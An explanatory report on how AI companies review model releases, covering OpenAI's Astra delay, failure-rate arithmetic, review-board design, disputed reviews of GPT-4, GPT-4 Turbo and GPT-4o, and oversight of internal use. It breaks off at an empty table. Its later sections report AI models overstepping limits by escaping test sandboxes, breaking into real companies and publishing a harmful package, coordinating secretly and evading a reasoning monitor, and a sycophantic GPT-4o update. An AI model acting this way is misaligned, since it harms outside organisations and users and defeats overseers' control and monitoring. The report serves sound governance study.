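Astra is an example of delay. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and told reporters it would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident,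 and it held back certain larger training runs for longer. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient. Two days later it released the model, initially limiting the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

Astra therefore went through a delay, new conditions and a limited rollout in four weeks. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting when it couldn't rule out the danger, since waiting for proof would have left the model under weaker controls for longer. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it halted only some of the work. It could reply that it specified those safeguards in August and let only compliant work continue. OpenAI didn't mention the SAG in either announcement, so the public can't tell what the group recommended or whether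 the leadership followed its advice.

The last outcome is refusal. Outsiders are least likely to hear about refusals, because a company has little reason to announce a product it decided not to launch.

### A hypothetical release in numbers

Suppose a new chatbot fails harmfully once in every 100,000 conversations, and the company expects 100 million conversations a week. That comes to 1,000 failures a week.

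The reviewers don't know this rate. Their file contains a test of 10,000 ordinary conversations, which at the true rate has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of showing no failures. A clean test of that size is also consistent with a much worse product. By the usual statistical rule, zero failures in 10,000 conversations puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at about three in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures a week. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at the true rate, the company would need to test about 300,000 conversations.

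Red-teamers can get around part of this problem by concentrating on situations where failures are likely. If this makes failures a thousand times more frequent, the same 10,000 conversations will produce about 100 failures. That gives reviewers plenty to study, but they can no longer estimate how often ordinary users will encounter them. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent average traffic.

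Now suppose the company has a safeguard that stops 80% of the failures, and can begin with 1% of its users.

| Decision | Expected failures a week | What the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve without the safeguard | 1,000 | About 52,000 failures a year |
| Approve with the safeguard | 200 | About 10,400 failures a year |
| Limit the safeguarded product to 1% of users | 2 | A small number of failures while it gathers evidence |
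| Delay until the safeguard stops 95% | 0, then 50 | Lost time, and a better product later |
| Refuse | 0 from this product | Users stay with what they have now |

The 80% is an estimate. If it comes from a test in which the safeguard stopped 80 of 100 attacks, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 71% to 87%, which would mean roughly 130 to 290 failures a week. The safeguard will also interrupt some harmless conversations. If it does this to one in 1,000, it will interrupt about 100,000 a week to stop 800 failures. Reviewers should ask for both numbers, because a product team that receives 100,000 complaints will want to turn the safeguard down.

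A first week with no observed failures is weak evidence that a limited rollout is safe. If failures average two a week, there is a 14% chance of seeing none in the first week, even with perfect monitoring. If the monitors catch only half the failures, that chance rises to 37%. Over four weeks with the same monitors, it falls to about 2%, so reviewers should set a minimum trial length before they agree to expand the rollout.

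Delay and refusal aren't automatically the safest choices either. If users would otherwise stay with an older chatbot that causes 400 failures a week, refusing the new one, with its safeguard, would mean 200 more failures a week. A four-week delay to improve the safeguard would cause 800 extra failures, and the improvement, which would prevent 150 failures a week, would take more than five weeks to make up for them. If engineers could add the improvement after launch, it would be better to release now on the condition that they do so, provided that somebody enforces that condition.

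Whether 200 failures a week is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are. Most people would probably accept 200 rude replies, but they would not accept 200 replies that encouraged suicidal users to harm themselves. In that case, the reviewers should at least demand the better safeguard first. A group like the SAG might never see such a case, because it looks for catastrophes.

### Designing the review body

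The same file could lead to different decisions at different companies, depending on how each set up its review body. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. Its "ethics board" is broader than a deployment safety board and can sit outside the company, but most of the paper's reasoning applies to both.

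*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews and includes no observations of how such boards work day to day. Between July and September 2023, the researchers held structured interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. They had contacted 35 people, whom they found through conferences, social media and personal recommendations. Eight of the 17 worked in industry, and three each came from universities, government and nonprofits. Eight interviewees had a review body at their organisation: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

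Schuett and colleagues listed six possible responsibilities for a board, from advising the directors to protecting whistleblowers. They considered the release decision one of the most important times to intervene, because the company can still fix a problem or stop the release. But they warned that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they expected the board to catch mistakes, so they recommended making clear what the board will and won't check. This matters a great deal for a part-time board that can do little more than read a summary.

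The eight review bodies in the interviews differed widely in how much they reviewed. Those in finance and some in health looked at every algorithm, while others read only the documentation or waited for developers to request a review. Several interviewees wanted the review body to be involved from the planning stage, when changes are easier to make.

A board set up as a separate legal entity can bind a company by contract, and its members' careers don't depend on the company's managers. For those reasons, Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to agree to one. An internal board, such as the SAG, has better access to information and understands how the company works, but executives can disband it, and its members have less protection if they recommend something unpopular.

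Schuett and colleagues thought that most boards needed technical, ethical and legal expertise. They preferred boards that choose their own later members, since a company that controls appointments can gradually change a board's direction. They also argued that a company should not be able to remove members because of what they decide. OpenAI's arrangement gives its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) little of this independence, because the leadership may not reappoint a member who displeases it.

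Interviewees described the membership of eight bodies. Five relied on volunteers, and three made membership part of somebody's job. Two interviewees had more volunteers than they needed, but another had trouble getting timely work from people whose main duties were elsewhere. The health bodies drew on clinicians, biostatisticians and experts in privacy or law. None of the eight descriptions included a patient or a customer.

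**Decision-making.** Schuett and colleagues pointed out that a high quorum or a large required majority can bias a board towards inaction. Whether inaction is dangerous depends on what happens when the board doesn't decide. If a product needs the board's approval to launch, deadlock keeps it off the market, but if executives can go ahead anyway, as at OpenAI, they make the decision without the board.

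Five of the eight bodies that Hadley and colleagues described could stop a project. The exceptions were one body each in technology, government and health. Of the five, one decided by majority vote, one by unanimous vote and one through its co-chairs, while the two in finance worked by consensus. In finance, a low-risk approval could be almost instant, and a complex one could take two weeks to a month. One health interviewee described a process of more than a year for tools that work with electronic health records.

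A board needs money and information, and the company usually controls both. Schuett and colleagues suggested indirect funding, such as the trust that Meta funds several years in advance for its Oversight Board, so that managers can't threaten the budget after a decision they dislike. They also warned that a company might delay information or bury it in long documents. A board should therefore check management's account against other sources, including employees it trusts and outside auditors. It also needs enough time, which became an issue when OpenAI shortened its testing of GPT-4o.

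### What practitioners said about success

Ten of the 17 interviewees told Hadley and colleagues that AI governance works best when organisations connect it to their existing controls. Banks, for instance, had long checked their financial models through risk management, so reviewing an algorithm was a familiar kind of task. Six mentioned support from leaders, and three of those considered it the most important factor. Staff paid attention when their bosses cared, and executives who were committed usually provided money and people.

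The most common obstacle, which 13 interviewees raised, was the tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven said people in their organisations thought governance lost money by slowing development. Others described review as unwelcome bureaucracy, or struggled to keep monitoring a tool after its release. Six found it hard to enforce responsibility, especially where the review body couldn't stop a project.

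Almost none of the interviewees could say how to tell whether a review body was working. Some counted reviews, approvals or overdue problems, but no one had a threshold for success. One pointed to the absence of public failures, which could just as well be luck. This affects the staff, because prevented accidents are invisible, and one interviewee said people in these jobs were often among the first to be fired.

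Hadley and colleagues concluded that review boards were among the more effective forms of internal governance. That is a reasonable reading of what practitioners told them, but it rests on impressions, since nobody compared similar products with and without a review. The researchers deliberately chose technical staff, who may not have known what happened higher up, and did not intend the sample to represent organisations in general. They also did the interviews before AI agents became common products, and only one of the eight bodies belonged to a technology organisation. The findings are therefore better evidence about hospitals and banks, where regulators had already made review routine, than about a company hurrying to release a frontier model.

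## How reviews have been skipped, disputed and rushed

Between 2022 and 2024, there were at least four actual or alleged problems with reviews that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to hold. Microsoft tested a model on the public before the joint DSB had cleared it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was accused of misinforming the company's directors about one set of approvals and a senior executive about the need for another. OpenAI also compressed its testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date.

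All four cases involve OpenAI, but that doesn't show its rivals are more careful, because similar problems at another company could easily have stayed private. Reporters went looking for reasons after OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023 and the company took him back within days. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued in 2024, and his lawyers questioned former executives and directors under oath.

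### The Bing test in India

Under the agreed process, the DSB had to review a model like GPT-4 before either company released it or built it into another product. But in 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India through its search engine, Bing, before the DSB had reviewed it.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, told the court about the Bing test on 7 May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself had not posed a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Campbell had joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, so she may have learned about the test from colleagues rather than seeing it herself.

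The New Yorker had published a longer account by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz a month earlier. It drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Farrow and Marantz reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a directors' meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

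Some of the documents came from people with reasons to be critical. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that they included memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, both of whom left to found AI companies. The central fact about the India test, that it involved GPT-4, no longer depends on those documents, though. Microsoft's spokesperson Frank Shaw at first denied it to The New York Times, but Madhyamam reported that the company later confirmed it.

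It is less clear what Altman knew. According to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, but someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan, because OpenAI advised against it. Perhaps less senior staff gave the advice, or perhaps Microsoft discussed the idea and then started the test without saying so. Altman's silence at the directors' meeting was a serious omission only if he had heard about the test by then.

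Members of the public used Bing in the limited trial, although Microsoft might have argued that such a trial wasn't a "first release" and so didn't need the DSB's approval. Some of these users may have had unpleasant experiences. Fortune (2023) described a conversation between a user in India named Gupta and an early version of the Bing chatbot, months before its public launch. The chatbot wrote that nobody would listen to Gupta or believe the complaint, and dismissed a threat to share screenshots as "a futile and desperate attempt".

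When the public version of the chatbot unsettled the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose in February 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is a fair argument for trials with real users, but Microsoft had already run one, and Gupta's conversation suggests that the chatbot had behaved similarly during it. The people preparing the launch either didn't receive the warning or went ahead despite it.

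Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in 2023 that the chatbot it had tested in India was based on "earlier models", and the company hadn't initially disclosed the tests. Microsoft later had to correct its denial about GPT-4, so its earlier description isn't conclusive.

In October 2023, Microsoft told the UK government that it and OpenAI had "exercised this review process" on GPT-4. The statement could be literally true, since the DSB could have reviewed the model after the Indian test. But a British official reading it would naturally have assumed that the review came before any member of the public used the model.

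Before the wider launch, OpenAI's team had also warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023). Microsoft launched the chatbot, then limited its responses after it behaved erratically.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

OpenAI's directors weren't on the DSB, so they needed someone to tell them its decisions. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one.

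That article summarises an account by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, and doesn't identify the enhancements or say whether any had already reached users. If OpenAI had not yet released the two unapproved ones, it had not yet broken the rule requiring review. But the directors would have believed that a safety check was complete when it wasn't, and would have had no reason to ask about it again.

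Altman may have made an honest mistake. Toner said at the trial that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as The Verge reported in *Making AI models is “more like alchemy than chemistry,” Toner says*. If the early DSB gave its approvals in loosely worded emails or at the end of a call, an executive could have misunderstood what it had agreed to. Still, getting two out of three wrong is a large error on a subject that Altman considered controversial, and he could have asked someone to check before the meeting.

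Altman's reported answers at the trial were more general and don't establish what he told the directors about the three enhancements, or why. He said he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to *Live updates*, a running account by the local broadcaster KTVU. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". Under cross-examination he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported.

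Other former directors described similar problems. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Shivon Zilis said they had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

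These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had both voted to fire Altman, so they had an interest in showing they were right. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But McCauley's complaint is plausible even if Altman didn't lie. Directors who hear about a safety review only from the person they are supposed to oversee can't easily tell whether they have the full story.

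### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

In the deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026, former chief technology officer Mira Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the DSB. When asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

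Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She testified that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker had identified it. Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025 provides stronger evidence. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, turned to a section of his memo headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". She called the episode "the Turbo matter" and asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

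In 2023, Sutskever sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo to help them decide what to do about Altman, whose dismissal he favoured. All the screenshots in the section on GPT-4 Turbo came from Murati, and he believed what she told him. He had never spoken to Kwon about the model. When Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, Sutskever said that he had thought he knew but now realised he hadn't. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

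The memo therefore adds little support to Murati's testimony, because she was the source for both. Kwon could confirm or contradict her much more reliably, since he would know what he had told Altman. Any message in which he gave an opinion on the review would be even stronger evidence.

Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a rival to OpenAI. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes how she supplied much of the material that helped turn the directors against Altman, and was then the first to sign the employees' letter demanding changes after the directors fired him. Toner testified that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow".

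On the other hand, Murati testified under penalty of perjury, as Futurism's *Under Oath* pointed out, and she described a specific conversation that Kwon could contradict. She also limited her criticism of Altman, calling it "completely management related" and saying that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times. She is probably right that Altman and Kwon told her different things, though she could only infer whether Altman had lied or misunderstood his lawyer.

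Altman may also have been right that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review, since it was a variant of a model that the DSB had already examined. Murati accused him of attributing this conclusion to the legal department when Kwon had told her something different.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to the Piedmont Exedra. This is hard to reconcile with Murati's testimony that she sent the model to the DSB. Her account deserves more weight than a lawyer's summary because she was directly responsible for the technology and her version is less damaging to Altman. But it also presents her as the person who saved the review process, and the DSB's own records would be the best way to check it.

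David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave an expert opinion based on Molo's version of events. He said that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. His point about process is sound, but Molo asked him to assume the facts and he did not investigate whether they were true, so his opinion can't help establish what happened to GPT-4 Turbo.

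### One week for GPT-4o

By 2024 OpenAI had a new internal process, separate from the DSB, in which the Preparedness team's test results went to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI said in May 2024 that the SAG made its recommendations "ahead of deployment", as two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, noted in a letter to Altman. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously.

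GPT-4o was the first big test of the new process. According to a 2024 Washington Post report that the Sun Journal republished, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and some members of the safety team felt pressure to meet it. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers then compressed their evaluations into one week.

Three people familiar with the matter described this to the Post, speaking anonymously because they feared retaliation. "We basically failed at the process," one said. Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, but a representative of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the most important fact, that the tests took one week.

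The representative argued that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the schedule was "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She cited extensive internal and external testing and said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

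OpenAI had made some sensible preparations. In April, the representative had agreed with company leaders, including Murati, that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The testers also practised for several weeks so that they could begin as soon as they had the final model. They lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

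The fallback plan made it easier to reject the new version, because executives could keep the date, the party and most of the publicity even if the tests went badly. But it could help only if a week was long enough for testers to find any problems. Dangerous abilities can take time to bring out, especially if the first approach fails and testers have to try another.

The SAG had even less time, and the Preparedness team warned it in advance that its analysis of the results would be limited as a result. A group that receives its evidence just before a launch can still notice an obvious failure, but it would struggle to question the testing method or ask for another experiment, because either could delay the launch.

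Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody the Post quoted said it had turned out to be dangerous. The main objection was that OpenAI had treated its widely publicized process as an afterthought the first time it mattered. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

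The Preparedness representative said the team's conclusion about the schedule was "Let's not do it again," and Held promised more time in future. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because of the model's cyber capabilities, which suggests that its leaders can now change a schedule when the danger is serious enough. But Astra is one very unusual release, so it doesn't show whether testers of more ordinary models have enough time.

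### What the verdict decided

*Musk v. Altman* ended without a ruling on any of these disputes. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, according to KTVU. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

Musk had accused Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly, and Microsoft of helping them. The law gave him two to three years to sue, depending on the claim. The outcome depended on whether he had met that deadline, so the jury didn't have to decide whether the DSB should have reviewed the model in India, or whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors.

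OpenAI won the case, but the verdict doesn't clear it of the safety allegations. The testimony isn't a finding against the company either. Musk said he would appeal. Even if he succeeds, the court will be deciding claims about a charity and its money, and the safety reviews are only part of the evidence.

Zico Kolter, the director who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in the company's defence that in his experience it had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He is well placed to describe OpenAI's recent practices, but he became a director in August 2024, after all four events, so his experience does not cover them.

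Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company, TechCrunch reported. This is relevant to Musk's motives, but it doesn't show that OpenAI followed its own rules.

### Fixing the weaknesses

Microsoft was able to launch the India test alone even though it and OpenAI had already agreed on a review, so another promise to consult each other wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI could have limited Microsoft's access to development and internal testing until the DSB had recorded its approval for public use, including small trials.

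The contract now seems to give OpenAI some leverage. Altman testified at the trial that Microsoft could commercialise artificial general intelligence only to the extent that OpenAI did, and would not receive research that OpenAI held back for safety reasons. But a company usually discovers a breach of contract after users have had access to the model. A technical lock would work sooner, though OpenAI would have found it awkward to lock Microsoft out of models running on Microsoft's own computers.

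The drawback is that each company could use safety as an excuse to delay the other's products. OpenAI and Microsoft were partners, but ChatGPT and Bing competed for users. Microsoft would reasonably want a deadline for the DSB's answer, written reasons for any refusal, and someone to settle a deadlock. Small trials would also take longer to start, which matters because, as Scott argued, some problems appear only when real people use a product.

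When directors depend on the chief executive for facts, a simple remedy is for the review body to send its decisions straight to them. The record for each proposal should include the date, the decision and any conditions. With this record, Toner could have checked Altman's statement about the three enhancements in a few minutes. Directors should also be able to question the chair of the review body without the chief executive in the room.

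OpenAI's directors had to get their information informally. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, one director, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots to support his complaints. Sutskever got most or all of them from Murati. He sent the directors his memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He later called the directors' process "rushed" and said they lacked experience.

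An official channel would have let the directors check these claims earlier and more calmly. OpenAI has since created the SSC, which Altman left in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). But direct reporting takes staff time, and directors have to understand what they receive. Reviewers may also become more guarded if they expect directors, and perhaps a court, to read their notes. A short, factual record of decisions is probably worth having, even if the discussion behind them is less formal.

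Murati had to compare two men's recollections to find out whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, because it was unclear who could exempt a model. To prevent this, the company could name one person who may grant exemptions, require a signed reason, and send a copy to the DSB, which could overrule the exemption. That person shouldn't be responsible for the product's launch. The model should go through review unless the DSB has the signed exemption, which is effectively the rule Murati applied.

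Kwon's legal department could say whether the agreement between the two companies covered a new variant, but it would need engineers and safety testers to determine whether the variant behaved differently enough to matter. An exemption should therefore include some test results as well as a legal opinion.

Nobody may want to sign an exemption, because the signer will be easy to identify if the model later causes harm, while an unnecessary review will only annoy the product team. The DSB could then receive every minor update and have less time for the important ones. A short review that compares a variant with the model it came from would take less of the board's time, provided that reviewers can ask for a full review when something looks wrong.

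To avoid setting a launch date before it has the evidence, OpenAI could set a minimum testing period that begins when testers receive the final model, with extra days for the SAG to read the results. It should announce a date only after the SAG has made its recommendation. If it needs a date earlier, for instance because it has booked a venue, it should have an older, fully tested version ready to launch, as it did with GPT-4o.

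A two-week minimum would delay even a model that everyone expects to pass, and a rival may release something similar in the meantime. If engineers deliver the final model late, the company may also have to pay its outside evaluators to wait or book them again. That could add substantially to the cost of evaluation, which already ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars for GPT-4o. Managers may also start treating the minimum as the normal length, so testers would need the right to extend it when they find something they don't understand.

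## Review before and after the release date

A review held only at launch misses harm that happens before or after it. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real organisations' computers during tests, and some of those models had no customers yet. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter users too much. To catch such problems, companies need some form of review before staff use or test a model, and again after its public release.

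### Use inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that the companies that build the most advanced AI systems will always use them first. Some systems may never go on sale. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, its developer might gain more by keeping it than by selling it to rivals. A body that reviews only releases would never examine such a model.

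The internal version can also be riskier than the public one. It may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and staff may use it to write the code that trains the next model. Stix and colleagues concentrated on two dangers. A "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could gain resources while helping to build its successors. AI that outsiders can't see could also give a company enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

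The proposal includes two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. Together they would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's safety policy and its rules on who may use which model, relying on technical monitoring and human review. The names suggest that the team would do the daily work and the board would oversee the larger decisions.

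The company would also test a model for scheming before staff could use it, and write a system card for internal use like the ones that accompany public releases. Employees would get access based on need and perhaps security clearance. Selected staff and government agencies would see the safety documents.

Under an arrangement like this, if a new coding model started looking for passwords that its task didn't require, the team could cut off the model's access the same day, and the board could decide later whether to restore it.

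It is hard to make the board independent because everyone at the company, including employees who would sit on it, benefits if a better model speeds up research. Outside members would have less to gain, but the company would have to show them its most secret work, and they would depend on staff to explain it.

Stix and colleagues called their proposal a first prototype and acknowledged that very little is publicly known about how companies use their own models. They addressed the proposal to companies, but also found that some laws on AI "deployment" could already cover internal use.

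OpenAI and Microsoft have taken some sensible precautions with their internal use of AI, but neither has described a separate board for it. OpenAI paused some internal work with Astra. Microsoft tried its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, with a few engineering teams before giving it to more, and limited which models could work on sensitive code.

### Tests that reached real companies

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face that began when OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had used an internal messaging board to help each other beforehand, without the company's knowledge.

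The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day, they had found that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three, and neither had noticed.

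The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they attack a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open in an environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs such tests. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems. A third broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

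Meta announced a similar case on 5 August and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished these cases from OpenAI's: Meta's and Anthropic's models had used access that people left open, while OpenAI's had found a way out by itself.

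Google's case became public in September. During a test by Irregular in May, its Gemini model had entered three websites that it treated as part of the exercise, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Kerns (2026) noted in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model reportedly took no information.

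Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident, which the company found in August. It had happened in January, in another test built by Irregular, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If somebody had noticed it then, Irregular might have checked its other environments before the incidents in April and May. A review body at one company would have had trouble seeing this pattern, since each company knew only about its own tests. Test suppliers should therefore have to tell all their clients quickly when a safeguard fails for one of them.

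### Which review covered the tests

None of the three companies that used Irregular appears to have said that a review body approved the tests in advance. A release board is poorly suited to approving them because it needs their results to decide on the release. Testers also run the model with reduced safeguards, so it may be most dangerous before the release review begins.

Since early April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Staff watched some high-risk tests live, but generally they ran automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

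Random sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare. The three incidents in the July account involved six runs out of 141,006. If Anthropic had checked a random 1% of the transcripts, it would have had about a 6% chance of including any from those six runs. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time. Anthropic has not published the size of its samples, so these figures are illustrative.

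Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

- Verify before each evaluation that the test environment is isolated as intended, and have the model itself look for ways out under close supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one.
- State in the prompt which systems the model may attack.
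- Monitor the run as it happens, and stop it and alert a person if the model goes beyond those limits.

The last rule matters even if the isolation works. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online, so a check for an open connection would not have helped.

Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents from its July account. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which examined the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the harmful software package because it relied on the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated.

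Anthropic's own first explanation was too generous in a similar way. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By 9 September it had concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that they were not in a simulation and had acted recklessly. In experiments on Mythos 5, staff edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, but the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

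Staff also built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this serious.

This evidence is therefore relevant to release decisions as well as to test security. Anthropic's partners already had access to Mythos 5 when the company learned what the model had done. Anthropic argued that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that the safeguards on its production models would add protection. That argument could justify keeping a model available, but a review body should re-examine it in light of the new facts. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether one did.

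It has brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. The first agreement lasts eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. This gives outsiders far more information than a published summary would, but the investigation comes after the damage.

### Monitoring and incident reports after launch

After a product is released, a company learns about problems from its own monitoring and from people who report them. Somebody then has to rank each report by severity and decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw the product.

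Microsoft keeps logs of how its AI systems behave and uses software to search them for attacks, including slow ones that unfold over many messages. Its 2026 report describes a case in which outside researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. A separate Microsoft platform had recorded the activity. Staff analysed more than 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. Without the second set of records, Microsoft would have had much less idea whether the flaw had harmed anyone.

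In 2025 Microsoft formalised incident playbooks, which are prepared instructions, across 13 topics. They give security, product and legal staff a single process, which they practise in drills. A product team that has never dealt with a dangerous chatbot reply can then start from a plan instead of having to work out whom to call.

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported or discovered issues, received over 11,000 submissions that year, or about 210 a week. More than 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. The larger figure counts submissions, not confirmed incidents or people harmed. Microsoft gives it in its account of AI incidents but does not explicitly say that all the submissions concerned AI.

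Many cases needed no repair. In Microsoft's breakdown of cases by impact, 28% were not vulnerabilities, 7.4% were not safety harms, and staff could not reproduce the problem in another 4.5%. Information disclosure accounted for 21.3%, and harm from the AI itself for 13%. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and indicate only rough proportions.

Microsoft ranks reports using its Bug Bar, a published list of categories and severity levels for AI security flaws and harmful content. Such a list helps employees give similar reports the same priority. It works best when a single example reveals the danger, as with a leaked password. A report that a chatbot called one user's foolish business plan brilliant would rank low on almost any scale, and so would the next thousand like it if staff ranked them one by one. Someone also needs to count the low-ranking reports and notice when many describe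 the same fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced that kind of fault in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

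| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
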